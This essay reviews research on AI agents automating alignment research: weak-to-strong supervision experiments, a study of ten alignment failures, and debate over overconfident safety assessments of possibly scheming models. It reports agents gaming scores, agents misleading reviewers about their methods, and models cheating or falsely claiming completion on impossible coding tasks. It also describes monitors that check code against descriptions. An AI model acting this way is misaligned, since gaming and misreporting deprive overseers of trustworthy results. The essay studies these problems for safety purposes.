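Suppose a system trained on past papers predicts that alignment researchers will soon take up a new way of monitoring AI agents. Funders read the forecast and set aside money for the method, researchers apply for the money, and two years later there are 50 papers on it. The forecast was right even if the method is useless.

Khosrowi argues that this makes the accuracy of such systems hard to interpret once people use them. When developers test a system on papers it could not have influenced, a correct forecast shows that it has learned something about how science develops. After release, a forecast may be correct only because researchers followed the system's advice. A system rewarded for accuracy could then do well by recommending whatever researchers were most willing to try.

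Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that automated advice could have on researchers. It could speed up good work they would have done anyway, lead them to good ideas they would have missed, or stop them wasting time on bad ideas. But it could also attract them to bad ideas they would have ignored, or draw them away from good ones. To separate these effects, someone would have to find out what researchers would have done without the advice, perhaps by giving it to only some groups.

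Even a forecast of what researchers will do that influenced nobody would be a poor recommendation by itself. Researchers may be likely to connect two ideas because the work is well funded or because two well-known laboratories already collaborate, but neither is a reason to think the connection is worth exploring. Khosrowi complains that developers often go from predicting research to recommending it without any independent standard of what deserves pursuit.

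The argument applies most strongly to training signals based on what researchers do or like. An agent's prediction doesn't make an experiment succeed, at least if someone else runs and scores it. That is a reason to prefer experimental results as a training signal where available. But an agent that chooses which experiments to run still shapes the evidence from which later agents learn.

### Agents with a number to improve

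Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study, published in April, of what agents can do when the feedback is good. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to increase the "performance gap recovered", which is

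(T − W) / (S − W),

where W is the weak model's score, S is the best score the strong model could reach, and T is the strong model's score after the weak model has taught it. If W is 60, S is 80 and T is 75, the strong model has recovered 75% of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days adapting four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over another five days and recovered 97%. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The work cost about $18,000.

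People had made the most important choices before the agents started. They picked the problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and they supplied that measure. The winning method also worked less well on other tasks. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, and the second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic applied the winning method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That was a small test of one method with simple scoring, so the agents' ideas might still work at production scale.

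Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by running many cheap experiments, finding by brute force the ideas that a researcher with excellent taste would have thought of. That is plausible when a reliable score identifies the best idea, but a large search also turns up more ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task where the model was supposed to predict whether code worked, an agent ran the code to find out. Anthropic caught and disqualified both. If the tricks had been less obvious or the reviewers less careful, the search would have produced an impressive but meaningless result.

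### Ten alignment failures

In a larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and power-seeking. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

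The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one test. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one additional benchmark from the agents.

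On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the team let agents improve the score on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

For seven of the problems, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities.

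The agents had large advantages in this comparison. They could see their results and try again, while the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with roughly four human ideas per problem, and the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually overstate how good the method is. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. Under this division, people would build the tests, agents would search for methods and people would refine what the agents find.

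An early experiment partly addressed the doubts about scale. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

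These results make it hard to argue that AI can't do useful alignment research. They also show how much the conclusions depend on the tests. For instance, a method failed the check on general abilities only if there was clear evidence of damage, which in practice meant a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Every reported method passed, yet the models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Someone who read only that the methods had passed would think they did less damage than they may have done.

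### Can sound research add up to a wrong conclusion?

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a company could become badly overconfident when it combines many such results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that its next model is not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). In the plan they examine, each generation of trusted agents helps to assess the next, and people gradually hand over more of the work. They set aside the danger that the agents might sabotage the research, and argue that even honest agents could produce an overconfident assessment.

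They give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same unproved assumption. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a company starts with a 50% suspicion that a model is scheming, and all ten papers find no sign of it. A model that isn't scheming always passes these tests. A scheming model passes half the time if the test method works and every time if it doesn't, and any method has a 10% chance of not working. The probability that a scheming model passes one test is then

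0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

If the ten papers use different methods with unrelated flaws, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. The chance that this model is scheming falls from 50% to about one in 400. But if all ten papers use the same method, the probability that a scheming model passes them all is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.10,

and the chance that this model is scheming is still about one in 11. Another hundred papers with the same method would hardly reduce it. Each paper may have reported its own results and uncertainty correctly. The company goes wrong by counting the papers as ten separate pieces of evidence.

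Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. Copies of one model share the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. They can produce far more papers than people can check. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

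Some of this already happens in easier work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can usually catch this in code by running the program, but they may not catch it in an argument about whether an experiment is relevant to a future model.

The best reply is in Carlsmith's essay, published a year earlier. He agrees that some alignment research is very hard to evaluate, but thinks people can automate the experimental part first because they are fairly good at judging experiments. They could then use huge amounts of this automated work to study the harder part, for example by testing ways for AI systems to help people check one another's arguments. The agents would only need to match the best human researchers, so their work might not be beyond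 human understanding.

Carlsmith also points out that people can judge the process behind research as well as the research itself. For example, suppose they can check an agent's answers to problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train it on problems of difficulty 1 and see whether it also does well at difficulty 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust it at difficulty 3. Companies also want reliable AI for biology and business, so they have a commercial reason to improve such methods.

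Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experimental and conceptual work can be separated so neatly. An agent that runs a safety test must choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply, and these small choices affect the final assessment. They also argue that success at checkable tasks doesn't show that a model will succeed at uncheckable ones unless people understand how models generalise. Carlsmith's example works only if the step from difficulty 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. This may be true for physics problems, but it is less clear for the step from reading one experiment correctly to judging what a hundred experiments imply about a new kind of mind.

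The August study supports Carlsmith's view of failures that people already know how to measure. It doesn't test the argument about overall assessments, because no agent had to combine evidence to judge whether a new model was safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues have shown how such a judgement could go wrong without anyone noticing, but not how often it would. They propose an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

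### Five practical proposals

The five proposals in the table would use hunch-like signals to guide research while limiting the harm those signals can do. Researchers have tried parts of each.

| Proposal | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Score hunches against later results | Tried for benchmark results and small experiments, but not for long alignment projects |
| Keep the signal for pursuit apart from reported confidence | Tried by Kanke as a way to test agents, but not to train them |
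| Give agents different priors | Tried by giving agents different starting points, with mixed results |
| Avoid rewarding expressed conviction | Tried indirectly, by training on outcomes and checking agents' descriptions against their code |
| Leave the choice of direction to people | Tried for the choice of method, but not for the choice of problem |

To score a hunch, an agent has to state it as a probability before the experiment. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose an agent thinks an experiment has a 20% chance of success. If it says so, its average penalty will be

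0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

If the model claims 80%, its average penalty will be 0.52, so it does best by reporting its actual confidence. Human researchers could keep the same kind of record.

The long wait for results is harder to deal with. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that people completed after the agent's training data ends, so the results exist but the agent doesn't know them. An agent could read the notes from the first month of a project, say what it would do next and predict how the project will turn out. This would give feedback in minutes on decisions that took people a year to test. But it would teach the agent only about projects that people chose to pursue, and the published conclusion could be wrong. A company would also have to test some of the ideas that its agents ranked last, as Kanke did.

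An agent that is scored on its forecasts and can choose which experiments to forecast will get the lowest penalties on trivial ones, where it can give a probability of 99% and almost always be right. Developers should therefore use a separate signal for which experiments are worth pursuing, as Kanke did by asking agents for both forecasts and rankings. A training system could score the forecasts for accuracy and the rankings for how much people learned from the results.

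Measuring how much people learned is the difficult part. For a different purpose, Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to produce a few new pieces of research that sum up a large collection, and scoring these by how well a second agent can use them to predict the collection's conclusions. A similar score could reward any experiment that improves predictions about many others. It would favour informative experiments over safe ones, though an agent could still learn a lot about something unimportant.

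Giving agents different priors should help keep them from all making the same mistake, much as stubborn scientists can help a simulated community. In the April study, Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers.

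The August study did not find the same benefit. Agents did no better when the team gave five of them different directions, each based on a human idea. Across the ten problems, the breadth of the agents' search did not correlate with their progress. The agents often converged on a single approach. On the flattery problem, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers. The team also tried accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In open-ended audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for flattery did worse.

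The agents in the August study also shared a survey of earlier research, which may have led them to good methods without variety. But both studies tested only whether variety helps agents find a method that scores well. Variety may be more valuable for checking safety conclusions, where agents can't use a score to correct a shared mistake. Giving each agent a different starting point probably isn't enough for that, because the agents are still copies of one model. Developers could use models from different companies, although these learn from much of the same text and may share many of the same errors.

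Training can easily reward expressed conviction by accident. Suppose two agents propose the same experiment. One writes that it could transform the field, and the other that it has a 20% chance of working. If reviewers prefer the first proposal, both agents will learn to sound excited, and reviewers will no longer be able to use that excitement to judge which experiments are promising. In the August study, eight of the 39 methods that involved confirmed cheating included attempts to mislead the reviewer about what the agent was doing. One agent planned to emphasise in its description how "genuinely generic" its training data was.

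Chen and colleagues guarded against this by making each agent describe its method before seeing any results, with no changes allowed afterwards. A monitor rejected any method whose code differed from the description in an important way. Only 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved confirmed cheating, and none of those became a reported result. Gong and colleagues avoided the problem because their main models answered with a single label and so had no chance to be persuasive. Neither study compared agents rewarded for confident writing with agents that were not, so the size of the danger is unknown. Making an agent care too much about success is also risky, since steering a model towards desperation made it cheat far more often.

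The last proposal is to let people decide what the agents work on. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He thinks AI can suggest ways to do this but can't yet judge whether a precise question captures the original worry. In March 2026, he did not expect this to change within 18 months.

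The August study doesn't test Africa's claim, although its result seems to point the other way. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. But a "direction" was a method for solving a problem that people had already chosen, with tests that people had already selected. The agents never had to decide whether flattery was worth studying or what should count as flattery. The result suggests that agents no longer need much help with tactical choices such as which method to use.

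Khosrowi raises a different difficulty, that people can't always set the goals before handing over the rest of the research. Researchers often discover what matters while they work. For example, progress in machine learning raised questions about fairness that became research topics. People who choose a direction once a year and see only the agents' final results may miss an odd finding that should have changed that direction. They would need to follow the experiments closely enough to form their own hunches.
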